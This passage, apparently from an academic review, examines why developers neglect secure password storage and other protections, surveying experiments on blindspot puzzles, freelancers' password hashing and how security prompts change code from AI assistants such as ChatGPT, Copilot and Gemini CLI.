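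Satisficing, Herbert Simon's term from the 1950s, means looking through options until one is good enough and then stopping. Simon reached the idea by argument, not experiment, reasoning that people can't compare everything they might do. In 2011, Caplin, Dean and Martin tracked people's provisional choices as they searched lists of options, and found that many behaved roughly this way.

A developer who stops at the first version of the form that runs is satisficing, with "it runs" as the standard. The developer never considered the risk of a breach, so better statistics about that risk should have little effect unless they change the standard. A test that fails whenever the database contains a readable password changes that standard directly, and should work even if the developer has no opinion about how likely a breach is.

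### Simple rules in the right place

Gerd Gigerenzer has argued for decades that psychologists are too quick to treat shortcuts like these as defects. He considers a simple rule rational if it suits the environment in which people use it, which he and his colleagues call ecological rationality. One of their examples is a rule for guessing which of two cities is larger. People check clues in order of reliability, such as whether a city is a capital or has a major football team, and base their guess on the first clue that separates the two. On many sets of data, this rule predicts new cases about as well as a statistical model that weighs every clue, partly because the model also fits chance patterns in a small sample.

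Many developers follow a rule like "copy the example in the framework's documentation". If the example hashes passwords, the rule produces secure code with little effort, and a developer who worked everything out alone would probably do worse. If the example stores passwords in plain text, the same reasoning produces an insecure default. Even the short samples in the clicking experiments may be useful. Wulff and colleagues found that the two options looked about twice as far apart in people's samples as in the descriptions, which makes choosing easier.

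Gigerenzer's account is persuasive for functional code, where a bad rule soon causes a visible failure and people drop it, but weaker for security, where a rule that leaves passwords readable can seem to work for years. It still suggests a useful test, which is to give similar developers the same task with two versions of the documentation, each containing a different example, and measure how much of the difference in their code comes from the example. If most of it does, there is little reason to attribute insecure code to attitudes to risk.

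### When somebody else pays

The other rival explanation is that neglecting security can be a sound decision rather than an error or a shortcut. Herley (2009) argues in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* that computer users are often right to ignore security advice because the burden of following it outweighs the benefit.

In one of Herley's examples, an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up. The average loss is 0.1 hours per user per year, so advice that takes every user more than about one second a day wastes more time than the attack does, even if it works perfectly. For phishing, he puts the share of victims at 0.37% a year. With the same ten hours per victim, inspecting web addresses for one minute a day would take a user 365 minutes a year to avoid an expected loss of 2.22 minutes. Users also don't bear most of the financial loss.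 Banks usually refund stolen money, and US rules limit a customer's liability to $50 if the customer reports the loss within two days.

In economics, an externality is a cost of a decision that falls on someone who didn't make it. Herley uses the word mainly for the indirect costs of crime, including the effort users spend following security advice. But the economic meaning matters more for developers, and it reverses his conclusion about what security effort is worthwhile.

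Suppose the site with 100,000 users has a 1% chance each year that someone steals the table, and that each user then loses half an hour changing passwords elsewhere. The expected loss is 0.01 × 100,000 × 0.5, or 500 hours a year. Even if hashing prevented only a tenth of that, two hours of work would save 50 hours a year. But if a breach would mean a 30-hour clean-up for the developer, the developer's own expected loss is 0.3 hours a year. A developer who knew the odds exactly, had no present bias and cared only about their own time could leave out the hashing for years before their expected loss exceeded the two hours saved. A developer deciding whether to read through code from an AI assistant faces the same trade-off between their own time and other people's losses.

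This is probably the strongest alternative to the psychological account, but Herley's evidence for it has a weakness. He treats users' neglect of advice as a sign that they have weighed it and found it not worth the effort, but by that reasoning any neglect would count as rational. He also points out that nobody has good data on how often weak passwords lead to compromised accounts. If so, users can't have done the calculation either. They may be right to ignore the advice without having good reason to think so. Developers often do care about their users, and an employer can penalize them for a breach.

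### Telling a bias from an incentive

Insecure behaviour alone doesn't show why someone took the risk. In an experiment by Christin and colleagues, 43% of participants were willing to run an untrusted program on their computer for a dollar. They may have underestimated the danger or had little on the machine to lose.

In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) set the risk of being hacked themselves. They built an imitation online bank and recruited 150 people, who could keep up to $5 from their accounts. Participants could turn on two-factor authentication, which meant entering a code from a text message at every login. The screen showed the chance of being hacked (1%, 20% or 50%) and how much of that risk the codes would remove (50% or 90%). A script then emptied accounts at random at the stated rates. The researchers could work out whether the protection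 had been worth it from the time people spent on the codes and an estimate of their wages.

Around half of the decisions were optimal by this standard. People turned on the protection more often when the risk was higher, as expected if they respond to incentives. They also tended to stick with their first-round choice, and they protected money they already had more readily than money they still had to earn. A pure cost calculation explains neither tendency. In the medium-risk conditions, the share of optimal choices rose from 58% in the first round to 69% in the second.

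People did worst when the risk was lowest. At a 1% risk that the codes would halve, protecting $5 was worth at most 2.5 cents each time the script ran, while twenty seconds of extra effort is worth about 4 cents at the US minimum wage of $7.25 an hour. The typical mistake was therefore probably too much protection, as prospect theory predicts for a small probability that people have read about, whereas developers protect too little.

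The participants were ordinary users who bore the whole loss and knew the odds, and developers differ on both counts. In a similar experiment, developers could all build a registration form for a site that faces simulated attacks. All of them would be told about the attacks, so that a penalty couldn't work merely by reminding people of security. The experiment would separately vary whether developers lose pay if the passwords leak, and whether they read the probability of a leak or learn it from a series of earlier sites.

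If hashing becomes common only when developers stand to lose pay, the result favours the incentive explanation. If developers who bear the full loss still leave out a protection that costs less than the loss it would be expected to prevent, they are making an error. If they do this mainly after working on a series of sites that had no breach, the error resembles the one in the clicking experiments. Incentives and error could both play a part, and the experiment would then show how much each contributes.

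Laboratory results on password storage need careful reading because the users in these studies are usually imaginary, and a participant who responds sensibly to incentives has no reason to protect them. Student A1's claim about what would have happened in a real company fits this incentive explanation.

### What a deadline adds

People often blame insecure code on deadlines. A deadline certainly makes deliberation more expensive. Let *v* be the hours a developer expects to save by checking the form's security, *t* the hours the check takes, and λ the value of an hour now compared with an ordinary hour. The check is worth doing if

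*v* > λ*t*.

With *v* = 0.5 and *t* = 0.25, a developer does the check on an ordinary afternoon (λ = 1). The day before a release, λ might be 3. The check then counts as 0.75 hours, which is more than *v*, so the developer skips it. If the developer has come to believe that *v* is 0.1 after years of releases without incident, or if someone else would do the repairs, the check isn't worth the developer's time on either day.

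None of the mechanisms above depends on a deadline. The students in Haifa could click for as long as they wanted but stopped after 15 draws. Thaler's students were under no time pressure when they asked for double the money to wait three months. The developers in the maintenance surveys were explicitly ahead of schedule.

Field evidence makes time pressure look more important, but time pressure is hard to separate from incentives. Rauf and colleagues describe a long-running study by Poller and colleagues of an organisation that had given its developers security audits and workshops. The developers kept concentrating on their daily tasks. Their managers regarded security as an implicit part of the job, and the developers didn't get time to work on it in detail. They lacked time for security only because the organisation had decided to spend that time on other things.

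A later deadline should therefore help developers who normally do the security check, but do little for the rest. A developer who considers a form finished once it runs will probably spend a free afternoon on the next feature.

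## Experiments on developers who write their own code

Experiments on developers have mostly tested the first half of premise 1, that people leave out security because nothing draws their attention to it. In some, developers read short programs and answer questions about them. In others, they build part of a website and researchers check how it stores passwords. Most of these experiments predate AI assistants.

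### Hints of increasing strength

Oliveira, Rosenthal and colleagues (2014), in *It's the Psychology Stupid*, gave 47 people, most of them professional developers, six short programs, each with a security flaw. As a cover story, the researchers said they were studying how developers think. For the first two programs, participants explained what the code did and made a small change to it, and nobody mentioned security. For the next two, they also had to say whether the code could produce unexpected results. For the last two, the researchers told them the code had a security flaw and asked them to find it.

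The researchers scored answers from 0 to 2 for how well they dealt with the flaw. The average was 0.31 with no hint, 0.90 with the question about unexpected results and 1.10 with the open warning. The 0.90 is the most useful figure for the theory, because the question didn't mention security. Afterwards, 28 of the 47 said that the question had made them think about vulnerabilities.

Some of the improvement may have causes other than the hints. Everyone got the hints in the same order, so by the third program they had also had practice and time to grow suspicious. With no hint, participants could repair a flaw if they noticed it, but nobody asked them to name one. The degrees of freedom in the statistical tests suggest that the main comparisons rest on about 20 people, not 47.

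More than half of the participants (25) knew about a type of vulnerability but failed to connect it with the program in front of them. These look like override failures, but some of these people probably had a knowledge gap. Of the 25, 17 missed the flaw in a bank's login page, which showed "Authentication failed" for an unknown username and "Login failed" for a wrong password. An attacker can use the difference to find out which usernames exist. Someone can know that attackers guess passwords by trial and error without knowing that two different error messages help them.

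Participants who recognised more types of vulnerability did score higher (*r* = 0.4). The theory predicts more specifically that hints help knowledgeable people most, but Oliveira and colleagues don't report a test of that.

### Puzzles with a trap

Application programming interfaces (APIs) are the ready-made functions that a language or library offers. Some of these functions have blindspots, which are security consequences that developers tend to overlook. In *API Blindspots*, Oliveira, Lin and colleagues (2018) gave 109 Java developers, 70 of them professionals, six puzzles each, four of which contained a blindspot.

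In one puzzle, a function called `setDate` takes text from the user, puts the word "DATE" in front of it and passes the result to the Windows command line. Typing a date changes the server's date, but typing `10-12-2015 && shutdown /s` changes the date and then shuts down the server. Participants had to choose the correct statement from five, which was that the function might do more than change the date.

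In *Blindspots in Python and Java APIs Result in Vulnerable Code*, Brun, Lin and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment with 129 Python developers and 22 new puzzles. Blindspots made a clear difference in both languages.

| Study | Developers | Correct without a blindspot | Correct with a blindspot | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oliveira and colleagues (Java) | 109 | 46% | 29% | 0.44 |
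| Brun and colleagues (Python) | 129 | 74% | 36% | 0.17 |

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. For Python, they fall from about 2.8 (0.74/0.26) to about 0.56 (0.36/0.64), a ratio of 0.2. The published 0.17 comes from a model that also allows for some developers being better at puzzles than others.

These effects are large, but their size doesn't show that inattention caused them. In the Java study, participants answered an indirect question about security for the puzzles with a blindspot and a question about functionality for the others, so the security questions may have been harder. Some blindspots also depend on facts that nobody could work out by thinking, such as that Java's function for the size of a file inside a zip archive returns −1 when the size is unknown. By contrast, anyone who knows how the command line works can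 solve the `setDate` puzzle by considering what a malicious user might type. An average over both sorts of puzzle mixes knowledge gaps with override failures. Brun and colleagues acknowledge that their design doesn't show why blindspots mislead people.

Python developers rated the puzzles with blindspots as no more difficult than the others, and they were about as confident in their answers. So they seem not to have noticed that anything was wrong. The theory predicts this if the first answer feels right and deliberation never starts, but we would also expect it from people who don't know about the danger.

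The results on complexity are harder to explain. In Python, the blindspot effect was largest in the simplest code and absent in the most complex. In Java, the pattern was reversed. Brun and colleagues speculate that Python developers become careless when code looks simple, but the same reasoning should apply to simple Java. Only three of the Python puzzles counted as highly complex, so the pattern may come from a few puzzles.

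Both teams also tested whether any traits predict success on blindspot puzzles. Measures of reasoning, working memory and processing speed did not predict success. Openness to experience, a personality trait, predicted success in Java but not in Python, and recalling a list of words after a delay predicted success in Python. With so many measures, one or two such findings could easily be due to chance.

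Experience made no detectable difference in either language, and Brun and colleagues report statistical evidence for the absence of an effect. This is the best support so far for the prediction that expertise helps little without a cue. However, years of programming are a poor measure of whether someone knows about a particular function. One puzzle depends on `input`, which in Python 2 runs whatever the user types as code. A developer could work for years in Python 3, where `input` only returns text, without learning to expect that. De Neys's version of the theory, in which practice makes the secure answer intuitive, is also about practice with the specific danger, which neither study measured.

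### Testing reflection directly

If missed vulnerabilities come from intuitive thinking, people who tend to question their first answers should miss fewer of them. Ivory and colleagues tested this prediction. They describe their study as the first on secure software development to use dual-process theory explicitly. In late 2023 they hired 37 freelance Python programmers through the website Upwork. They turned away 89 other applicants, some because AI seemed to have written their applications. The advertisement offered a "code review" and didn't mention security.

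Each participant solved eight of the Python puzzles, six of which had a blindspot. They then took Frederick's CRT and the CRT-2, a version that depends less on arithmetic. They also completed a questionnaire about how rationally or intuitively they usually make decisions, and answered questions about optimism, experience and security knowledge.

The odds of a correct answer were 0.28 times as high for puzzles with a blindspot as for puzzles without one (*p* < .001). But only two puzzles had no blindspot, and if those two were easy, the ratio would be low even if blindspots had no effect. The final analysis also treats all 37 × 8 = 296 answers as independent and doesn't account for some puzzles being easier than others. Recruiting more people wouldn't solve this problem, since the comparison would still depend on the same two puzzles.

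The results for individual differences were mostly negative. The Bayes factors in the table compare how well the data fit an effect with how well they fit no effect. A value below about 0.33 is evidence against an effect, and one between 0.33 and 1 is inconclusive.

| Measure | Expected effect on solving blindspot puzzles | *p* | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection (CRT-2 alone) | Better | .077 | 0.93 |
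| Rational style | Better | .224 | 0.38 |
| Intuitive style | Worse | .726 | 0.18 |
| Optimism | Worse | Not significant | 0.01 |
| Programming experience | None | .163 | 0.09 |
| Security knowledge | None | .840 | Below 0.01 |

The results for reflection and rational style, the two measures closest to a tendency towards Type 2 processing, were inconclusive. A sample of 37 has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.45, and a lower chance of detecting a weaker one.

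The reflection scores have a worse problem, because 29 of the 37 participants (78%) got full marks on the original CRT, compared with 17% of Frederick's sample. None of the participants scored zero. Programmers may be unusually good at such problems, but Ivory and colleagues suspect that some participants used ChatGPT. It solved six of the seven questions from the two tests when they tried it, and their instructions hadn't told participants to work without help. Even if everyone answered honestly, a test on which most people get full marks can't distinguish well between more and less reflective people.

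Ivory and colleagues then generated 740 simulated observations, an average of 20 per real participant, to estimate how many participants a future study would need. They added random noise to the predictors in the data from the 37 participants and left the puzzle results unchanged.

A simple example shows why the larger number isn't new evidence. Suppose that reflection and puzzle scores happen to correlate at *r* = 0.2 among the 37, although there is no real connection between them. The usual test statistic is

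*t* = *r*√(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²),

which here is 1.2, with a *p*-value of about 0.24. Noise as widely spread as the reflection scores themselves lowers the correlation to about 0.14. But with *n* = 740, *t* rises to 3.9 and *p* falls to about 0.0001. The coincidence now looks like a firm result, although nobody has tested another developer.

The simulation can still help with planning, since it suggests that about 93 participants would give an 80% chance of detecting the CRT-2 effect, if the effect is real and as large as it appeared. But the simulation also gave the original CRT a negative effect, although both tests are supposed to measure the same thing. Ivory and colleagues go further than the results support when they conclude that reflection and a rational style are linked to better performance and an intuitive style to worse. The first two links were not statistically significant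 among the real participants, and even the simulation showed no link for intuitive style. The study gives the theory little support, but it is also too weak to count against it.

### Optimism about one's own code

The clearest psychological finding among the 37 freelancers was optimism. They estimated how likely the average developer was to produce software with each of five common vulnerabilities, and later how likely they were to do so themselves. On the resulting scale, 100 means that people see themselves as average. The mean was 126, and the lowest score was 95. The same team had already found this tendency in *Recognizing the Known Unknowns* (2023), a study of freelancers and computer science students.

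Harris and Hahn's objection applies here too. These freelancers had passed a screening that rejected about 70% of applicants, so many of them may really have been better than average. Optimism also didn't predict how many blindspot puzzles they solved. But the puzzles contained other people's code, and optimism might matter more when developers decide whether their own code needs review.

Confidence in a particular answer was more informative. Each extra point on a ten-point scale multiplied the odds of being right by 1.23, enough to raise a 50% chance to 55%. In another analysis, which included difficulty and familiarity, confidence had no significant effect. If the first result holds up, developers have some sense of when they've hit a blindspot, much like Ana's faint sense that something is missing in the example from De Neys's model.

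### What students stored

In *Why Do Developers Get Password Storage Wrong?*, Naiakshina, Herzog and colleagues (2017) paid 20 computer science students €100 each to spend up to a day building the registration feature of a social network. They told ten of them to store the passwords securely. The other ten thought the study was about how easy Java frameworks are to use. Half of each group used Spring, a framework with ready-made functions for secure password storage, and half used a framework without them.

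The researchers scored the code on the seven-point scale that Yardim and colleagues later used with AI assistants. All ten students without the security instruction scored 0. Of the ten with the instruction, four scored 6, which the researchers counted as secure, and one scored 5.5. Two students stored plain text even though the researchers had told them not to.

These students weren't obviously rushed. Those without the instruction worked for between two and six and a half hours, and they could look up anything. Of the 20 students, 15 had stored passwords in earlier projects. One student without the instruction rated his knowledge of secure password storage at 7 out of 7 and scored 0. The student with the lowest score for general security expertise had the instruction, used Spring's ready-made function and scored 6. Both cases fit the idea that knowledge makes little difference until something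 prompts people to use it.

The best evidence that a cue helps comes from an accident in a pilot study. Seven students did the task and then filled in a survey that included questions about secure password storage. After reading them, some of the students who hadn't been told to store passwords securely went back and added secure storage to their code. The survey contained no instruction to do this, so these students apparently knew what to do (or how to find out) and needed only a reminder. But this was a handful of people in a round that the researchers discarded because students who ran out of time had been giving up. The questions may also have revealed what the experimenters wanted to see.

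### What freelancers stored for a client

The team later repeated the experiment with another 20 students. Across both studies, 12 of the 20 students with the instruction added some protection, and none of the 20 without it did, although two tried and gave up. Of the 28 who handed in insecure code, 15 said they would have protected the passwords for a real employer.

Naiakshina, Danilova and colleagues (2019) checked this claim in *If you want, I can store the encrypted password* by posing as a start-up that had lost its developer. They hired 43 freelancers to finish the registration code for a photo-sharing site. They offered some €100 and others €200, and asked about half to store passwords securely. One freelancer suspected a study, so the researchers left him out of the main comparison. The table shows how many of the others hashed the passwords in the first version they submitted.

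| | Offered €100 | Offered €200 |
|---|---|---|
| Asked for secure storage | 5 of 9 | 8 of 12 |
| Not asked | 1 of 11 | 3 of 10 |

When the client asked for security, 13 of 21 freelancers hashed the passwords, compared with 4 of 21 when the client didn't (*p* = .03 after correction for multiple tests). So working for a seemingly real company didn't make most freelancers protect the passwords without being asked. Thirty freelancers said that they store passwords securely without being told to, but 14 of them had first sent insecure code. This is a good reason to doubt student A1's similar claim in the later experiment with AI.

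"Hashed" is also a generous standard, since five of the 13 used MD5, an outdated fast hash, without a salt. The instruction increased the number of freelancers who tried to store passwords securely much more than the number who scored 6, which was five with the instruction and two without it.

The researchers also wrote to the 18 freelancers who had submitted plain text, asking them to store the passwords securely. This came close to testing the same people with and without a cue:

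- Four of the 18 then scored 6. One of them added BCrypt in four minutes.
- Eight used a single round of a fast hash with no salt. One called the job "a piece of cake" and added MD5 in ten minutes.
- Six used Base64 or encryption with a key, both of which scored 0. Anyone who gets hold of the key can undo the encryption.

The first four clearly had the knowledge or could find it, but had not applied it. At least some of the others lacked the knowledge, such as one freelancer who used Base64 and said that it was very hard to decrypt. But the researchers had decided to accept anything that looked hashed, so freelancers who knew a better method had little reason to use it.

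Higher pay may have made the code more secure, but the experiment was too small to tell. At €100, 6 of 20 freelancers hashed the passwords in their first version, and at €200, 11 of 22 did (*p* = .22 before correction). The experiment also wasn't a strong test of the incentive explanation, because freelancers got the same fee whether or not the passwords were safe. Pay had a clearer effect on whether freelancers took the job. When the offer mentioned security, 11 of 31 accepted €100 and 14 of 20 accepted €200 (*p* = .02). When it didn't, 12 of 18 accepted the lower fee. The freelancers who accepted €100 with the security instruction may therefore have been unusually willing to do the extra work, which could explain part of the instruction's apparent effect.

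### A cue, an order or slower thinking

There is fairly strong evidence that most developers need a prompt before they will protect stored passwords. Few students or freelancers did so unasked, and many more did when asked. Four freelancers hashed the passwords without being asked, and two of them did it well. Even with a prompt, the storage was often insecure, as the MD5 and Base64 solutions show.

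The prompt added a requirement to the job as well as drawing attention to security, so it is unclear whether it worked by reminding people of something they had overlooked. Ten freelancers, including some whose instructions did mention security, said that security should be part of the task description. One asked for another €20 to add it. Another asked whether he should store the passwords securely, then submitted code that stored them in plain text before the researchers could reply. He had already thought about security, so a missing cue can't explain his choice. An older survey by Bonneau and Preibusch also suggests that incentives matter. Of the 150 websites they examined, those that stored payment details handled passwords better than content sites, which had less to lose.

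The question about unexpected results and the accidental reminder in the pilot study are better evidence that attention matters, because neither added a requirement. But the question always came after two programs whose flaws were easier to miss, and the reminder affected only a few students. A stronger experiment would randomly assign developers to receive either a question that hints at security or an equally long question about functionality.

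The evidence that developers overlook security because of Type 1 processing is much weaker. None of these experiments put developers under a memory load or compared quick answers with slow ones, and the only direct attempt to measure reflection probably failed. The students may have spent their long hours deliberating about the database connection, so those hours don't refute the theory. The lack of any effect of working memory doesn't refute it either, since a large working memory doesn't help someone who never starts to think about security. But a simpler account, in which people attend to what they are asked to do and miss much of the rest, predicts the same results without assuming two types of thinking.

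A memory load could separate the two accounts. Developers would read code like the `setDate` puzzle, half of them while remembering a string of digits, and half of each group would also be asked "what could a malicious user type here?" If the question works by starting Type 2 processing, it should help much less under the memory load. Among developers who aren't asked the question, the digits should have little effect on how many flaws they find, because they weren't deliberating about security anyway. If the question merely reminds people of a rule they already apply automatically, it should help about as much with the digits as without them.

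## What developers ask an AI for

Developers once had to do some research and write some code to protect a password, but with an AI assistant they only need to add a few words to the request. Premise 2 of the transfer argument implies that they will still leave those words out, for the same reasons they used to leave out the code. *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings* (2026), an experiment with 400 AI-generated web applications, found that an explicit security instruction cut the number of reported flaws by about a third.

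### The registration form again, with ChatGPT

Yardim and colleagues ran their password study with 21 students between August and November 2023 and with 80 freelancers between February and June 2024. Participants could use any AI assistant, and most of those who used one chose ChatGPT. The paper doesn't list the versions.

The researchers randomly divided the freelancers into four groups of 20. The first group got only the task. The researchers told the second to use an AI assistant, the third to store the passwords securely, and the fourth to do both. The table shows the first version each freelancer submitted.

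| Extra instruction | Plain text | Hashed | Mean score (out of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 4 | 1.3 |
| Use AI | 17 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Store passwords securely | 3 | 16 | 4.0 |
| Both | 6 | 14 | 3.3 |

One freelancer in each of the first two groups never got the form working, and one in the third scored 0 without the researchers counting the solution as plain text. The plain-text column also includes at least six people who used Base64. (For the last group, the paper's text gives seven plain-text solutions, but its list of individual results shows six.)

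Of the 40 freelancers given the security instruction, 30 hashed the passwords in their first version, compared with 6 of the 40 who weren't given it. The instruction to use AI had no detectable effect, with or without the security instruction. Of those who got the security instruction, 31 said they would have stored the passwords securely anyway. But the groups were random, so if that were true, a similar number in the other group should have hashed the passwords, and only 6 did.

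Time pressure is a poor explanation, because freelancers had up to eight hours and half finished in under four hours and 40 minutes. However, they earned a fixed $215 for the code, so they had some reason to stop early.

These figures describe finished code, but premise 2 is about requests. A freelancer might have asked ChatGPT about a database error and written the password-saving line by hand. Recordings of the students' screens give a closer view of what they asked for, but only 8 of the 21 students got the form working, so their results are best read as individual cases. Student A1, who took ChatGPT's functional suggestions and left out BCrypt, handed in the form after less than three of the eight available hours. Student A2 said security "did not appear to be required". Student A4 also had no security instruction but looked up hashing and salting, read that Argon2 was recommended, and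 then asked Microsoft Copilot for "java argon2id". A4 scored 7, the only full score in either part of the study.

The results are evidence against the view that developers neglect security because it takes too much effort. In the earlier example, a developer who cared only about their own time could sensibly skip two hours of security work that would save an expected 0.3 hours a year. But typing "store the passwords securely" takes about ten seconds, far less than the 0.3 hours (18 minutes) it could save. Among the freelancers without a security instruction, 20 used AI and got the form working. Only three of them hashed the passwords in their first version, about the same rate as among those who worked without AI (3 of 18).

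The ten seconds understate the effort, because a secure answer can create more work, as student SA4 found with BCrypt. A laboratory site also has no real users, so anyone who takes that into account would expect no loss from insecure code. Still, if effort were the main obstacle, reducing it this much should have produced some visible improvement.

### Whether the assistant helped those who asked

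In the group with both instructions, all 13 freelancers who used AI hashed the passwords in their first version, but only one of the seven who didn't use AI did. The mean scores were 4.6 with AI and 0.9 without. Yardim and colleagues conclude that AI improves password storage when developers also have a security instruction.

The freelancers chose whether to follow the instruction to use AI, so the comparison can't show that AI caused the difference. That instruction was next to the security instruction in the task description, so someone skimming could easily have missed both and would then appear in the data as a person who didn't use AI and stored plain text. Not everyone in this group had missed the security instruction, since three of the seven believed their first version was secure.

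The group given only the security instruction is a useful check because not using AI there was no sign of careless reading. In that group, 9 of the 11 people who used AI hashed the passwords in their first version, as did 7 of the 9 who didn't. Comparing whole groups avoids self-selection but also provides little evidence about AI, since 13 people used it in one group and 11 in the other.

The researchers also credit AI with the improvement since the 2019 experiment by Naiakshina and colleagues, but most of it must have another source, perhaps better libraries or the different website used to hire freelancers. In the 2019 experiment, freelancers' first versions averaged 0.4 without a security instruction and 1.8 with one. The new freelancers who did not use AI averaged 1.4 and 3.7 in the corresponding groups.

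### What one message brought out

As in 2019, when freelancers submitted code that stored passwords in plain text, the researchers asked them to store the passwords securely. Of the 32 who had received no earlier security instruction, 16 then scored 6, which the researchers count as the industry standard, compared with 4 of 18 in 2019. So half of the 32 either knew a good method or could find one quickly, but didn't use it until someone asked.

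Finding a secure method has become easier. Students SA1 and SA5 didn't know what a salt was before the study, but both asked ChatGPT for secure password storage and handed in code with a salt. SA5 still couldn't explain salting in the interview afterwards. The difference between Ana, who knows about hashing but forgets it, and Ben, who has never learned it, therefore matters less than it did, because Ben no longer needs to be taught about hashing if he can be prompted to ask for secure storage.

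In the earlier model of cues and knowledge, an assistant that can fill knowledge gaps makes a cue more useful but does little without one. Suppose *p* stays at 0.1 and an assistant raises Ben's *k*, the chance that deliberating about security gives him a secure answer, from 0.05 to 0.6. With few cues (*c* = 0.1), his chance of writing secure code rises only from 10% to 15%. With a strong cue (*c* = 0.6), it rises from 13% to 42%.

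How secure Ben's code is may depend on how he words his request. SA3 and SA4 both avoided BCrypt and got SHA-256 from ChatGPT instead. SA3 asked how to hash a password "using a random salt", got a salt and scored 5, while SA4 asked only how to hash a password and scored 2. The researchers suspect that the wording made the difference, which is plausible, but two conversations can't establish it.

### Professionals who knew that security counted

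*Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (Mousavi, Islam and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test of the idea that developers only need a reminder about security. The researchers hired 44 professional developers and told all of them that their code would be judged for security as well as correctness. The paper gives no dates for the sessions. The assistant was GitHub Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

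Each developer did two tasks in Java, one with Copilot and one without AI. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server using TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses. The other was to make an application count the unread messages in a user's Gmail account using OAuth, which lets people give an application access to their data without giving it their password.

Everyone completed the TLS task, averaging 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without. On the OAuth task, Copilot raised the number of working solutions from 10 of 22 to 20 of 22 and cut the average time from 62 minutes to 23. No solution to either task was fully secure, with or without Copilot.

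That last result can't show whether Copilot or the warning about security made a difference, because a solution counted as fully secure only if it avoided every flaw on the researchers' list, and all the developers made some of the same mistakes. For example, nobody checked that the certificate matched the server's name. On the items where results varied, the differences were small. In the TLS task, 18 of the 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of the 22 without it allowed outdated versions of the protocol or didn't specify a version.

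Only seven of the 44 developers mentioned security in their prompts to Copilot, and five of those had copied the words from the task description. One such prompt asked for a socket "to securely connect to the server". Copilot's answers to these five prompts still contained one or two of the three TLS flaws the researchers were looking for.

Counting mentions of security probably makes the developers look more careless than they were. In the password study, security was a separate requirement that a request could leave out. But a developer who asks for a TLS connection has already asked for a security feature, and may reasonably expect a competent answer to be secure. These developers didn't specify which version of the protocol to use or what to check before trusting the server.

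Two developers raised security deliberately, and both rated their own knowledge of the relevant protocol as high or very high. C9 got the OAuth code working and then asked Copilot to review it "from a security perspective". Copilot recommended storing credentials in encrypted files or a dedicated vault, but C9 stopped there without changing the code. D6 opened the TLS task by telling Copilot that it was a "tech architect and security expert". Copilot returned code with all three flaws. One of them made the program accept any certificate, and Copilot included a note to replace that part before real use. D6 asked for another check, and Copilot fixed the certificate problem.

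Developers had two hours to complete both tasks. Those who had Copilot for OAuth finished both in about 50 minutes on average, so they had more than an hour left that they could have spent on security.

### What a request for review repaired

After the study, the researchers reopened the chat sessions of the 38 developers whose histories had survived and added one more message: "Please review the code and improve it based on security best practices". The results depended heavily on the flaw.

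| Flaw | Copilot's response to the review request |
|---|---|
| Outdated or unspecified TLS version | Fixed 13 of 14 cases |
| Accepting any certificate | Fixed the only case |
| No check of the server's name | Fixed 42%, and gave relevant advice in 45% of the rest |
| Application secrets in the code or in unencrypted files | Advised against it, without a fix |
| Access tokens in unencrypted files | Suggested hidden files or stricter file permissions, which the researchers consider inadequate |
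| Missing OAuth protections | Neither fixed nor mentioned |

The missing OAuth protections included the state parameter and PKCE. The state parameter is a random value that ties Google's reply to the session that requested it. PKCE proves that the application collecting the login is the one that started it.

Copilot's insecure choice of TLS version was mostly due to the missing request, since it produced the secure version almost every time when asked. For OAuth, a general request for security helped little, and a developer would have had to know about PKCE to ask for it by name. Password hashing resembles the TLS case because it has a standard answer that assistants readily give.

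The researchers sent the message themselves, so the table shows what Copilot could produce when given one more sentence. It doesn't show what developers would have done with the answer, and C9's session is a reason to be cautious about predicting that.

### Straight after an interview about security

Between November 2025 and January 2026, Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers about how they handle security, how they check code from AI tools and whether such code had ever caused them a security problem. These questions should have been an even stronger cue to think about security. Fourteen of the developers went straight from the interview to a programming task with Gemini CLI, running Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the researchers' main count, none of them included security in their first prompt, and only two later caught a problem that the task hadn't mentioned.

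Several participants had just shown that they knew what to look for. Participant P2 said in the interview that code from AI "can look correct but still be insecure". P11 named hard-coded keys and plain-text passwords as typical signs of insecure code. Before starting the task, P11 even wrote a file of standing rules for the assistant, covering code style and error handling. The researchers call this difference between what people know and what they request the "prompting gap".

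The study's design may make the gap look wider than it is. Sessions lasted 45 to 60 minutes and the interviews took about 35, which left most people 10 to 25 minutes for the task. Nobody was paid. Participants also chose among three tasks, and security was more relevant to some than to others. Six people worked on the upload function that mixed up different users' files, and a developer could fix that bug completely without thinking about attackers.

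The task of updating a user's profile has a different problem. In its description, the client sends the user's ID number along with the new name and biography. The insecure endpoint described earlier, which trusted this number, did what the description seemed to require. P10, who had about a year and a half of professional experience, noticed the flaw immediately, while more senior participants missed security problems in their own sessions.

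The other developer who caught a security problem, P12, needed no special knowledge to do it. After fixing the upload function, P12 asked the assistant whether any security concerns remained. The assistant replied that attackers might flood the service with traffic, which P12 admitted to not having considered. Nobody else among the 14 developers made this kind of request. Mousavi and colleagues later sent the same kind on behalf of their developers.

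### Why a cue was not enough

If developers leave security out of their requests because nothing reminds them of it, these two groups of professionals should have done better. Neither study had a comparison group without a reminder, so the warning and the interview may have helped a little, but they clearly didn't help enough.

A lack of knowledge probably explains much of the flawed OAuth code, but it is a weaker explanation for why developers didn't ask for security. Mousavi and colleagues collected two ratings from each developer of the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely", and only 11 of the 88 were disagreements. Developers who had never heard of PKCE wouldn't notice it was missing. In the password study, too, several freelancers refused to revise Base64 solutions because they thought the passwords were already safe. But developers don't need to understand OAuth to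 type "make this secure", and P12 got something useful from a question almost as vague.

Perhaps developers expect the tool to take care of security without being told. P11 said of the assistant, "It should know about these things better than me." Leaving security out of the request would then be a way of delegating it. But most of what developers say suggests otherwise. Most of those interviewed by Bappy and colleagues didn't fully trust AI with security, and 14 of the 21 students in the password study said they didn't trust its security suggestions. People can still rely on a tool they say they distrust. If reliance on AI were the main cause, the freelancers told to use it should have protected passwords less often than those given only the task. Two of the 20 told to use AI protected them, compared with four of the 20 given only the task, but this difference is too small to support a conclusion.

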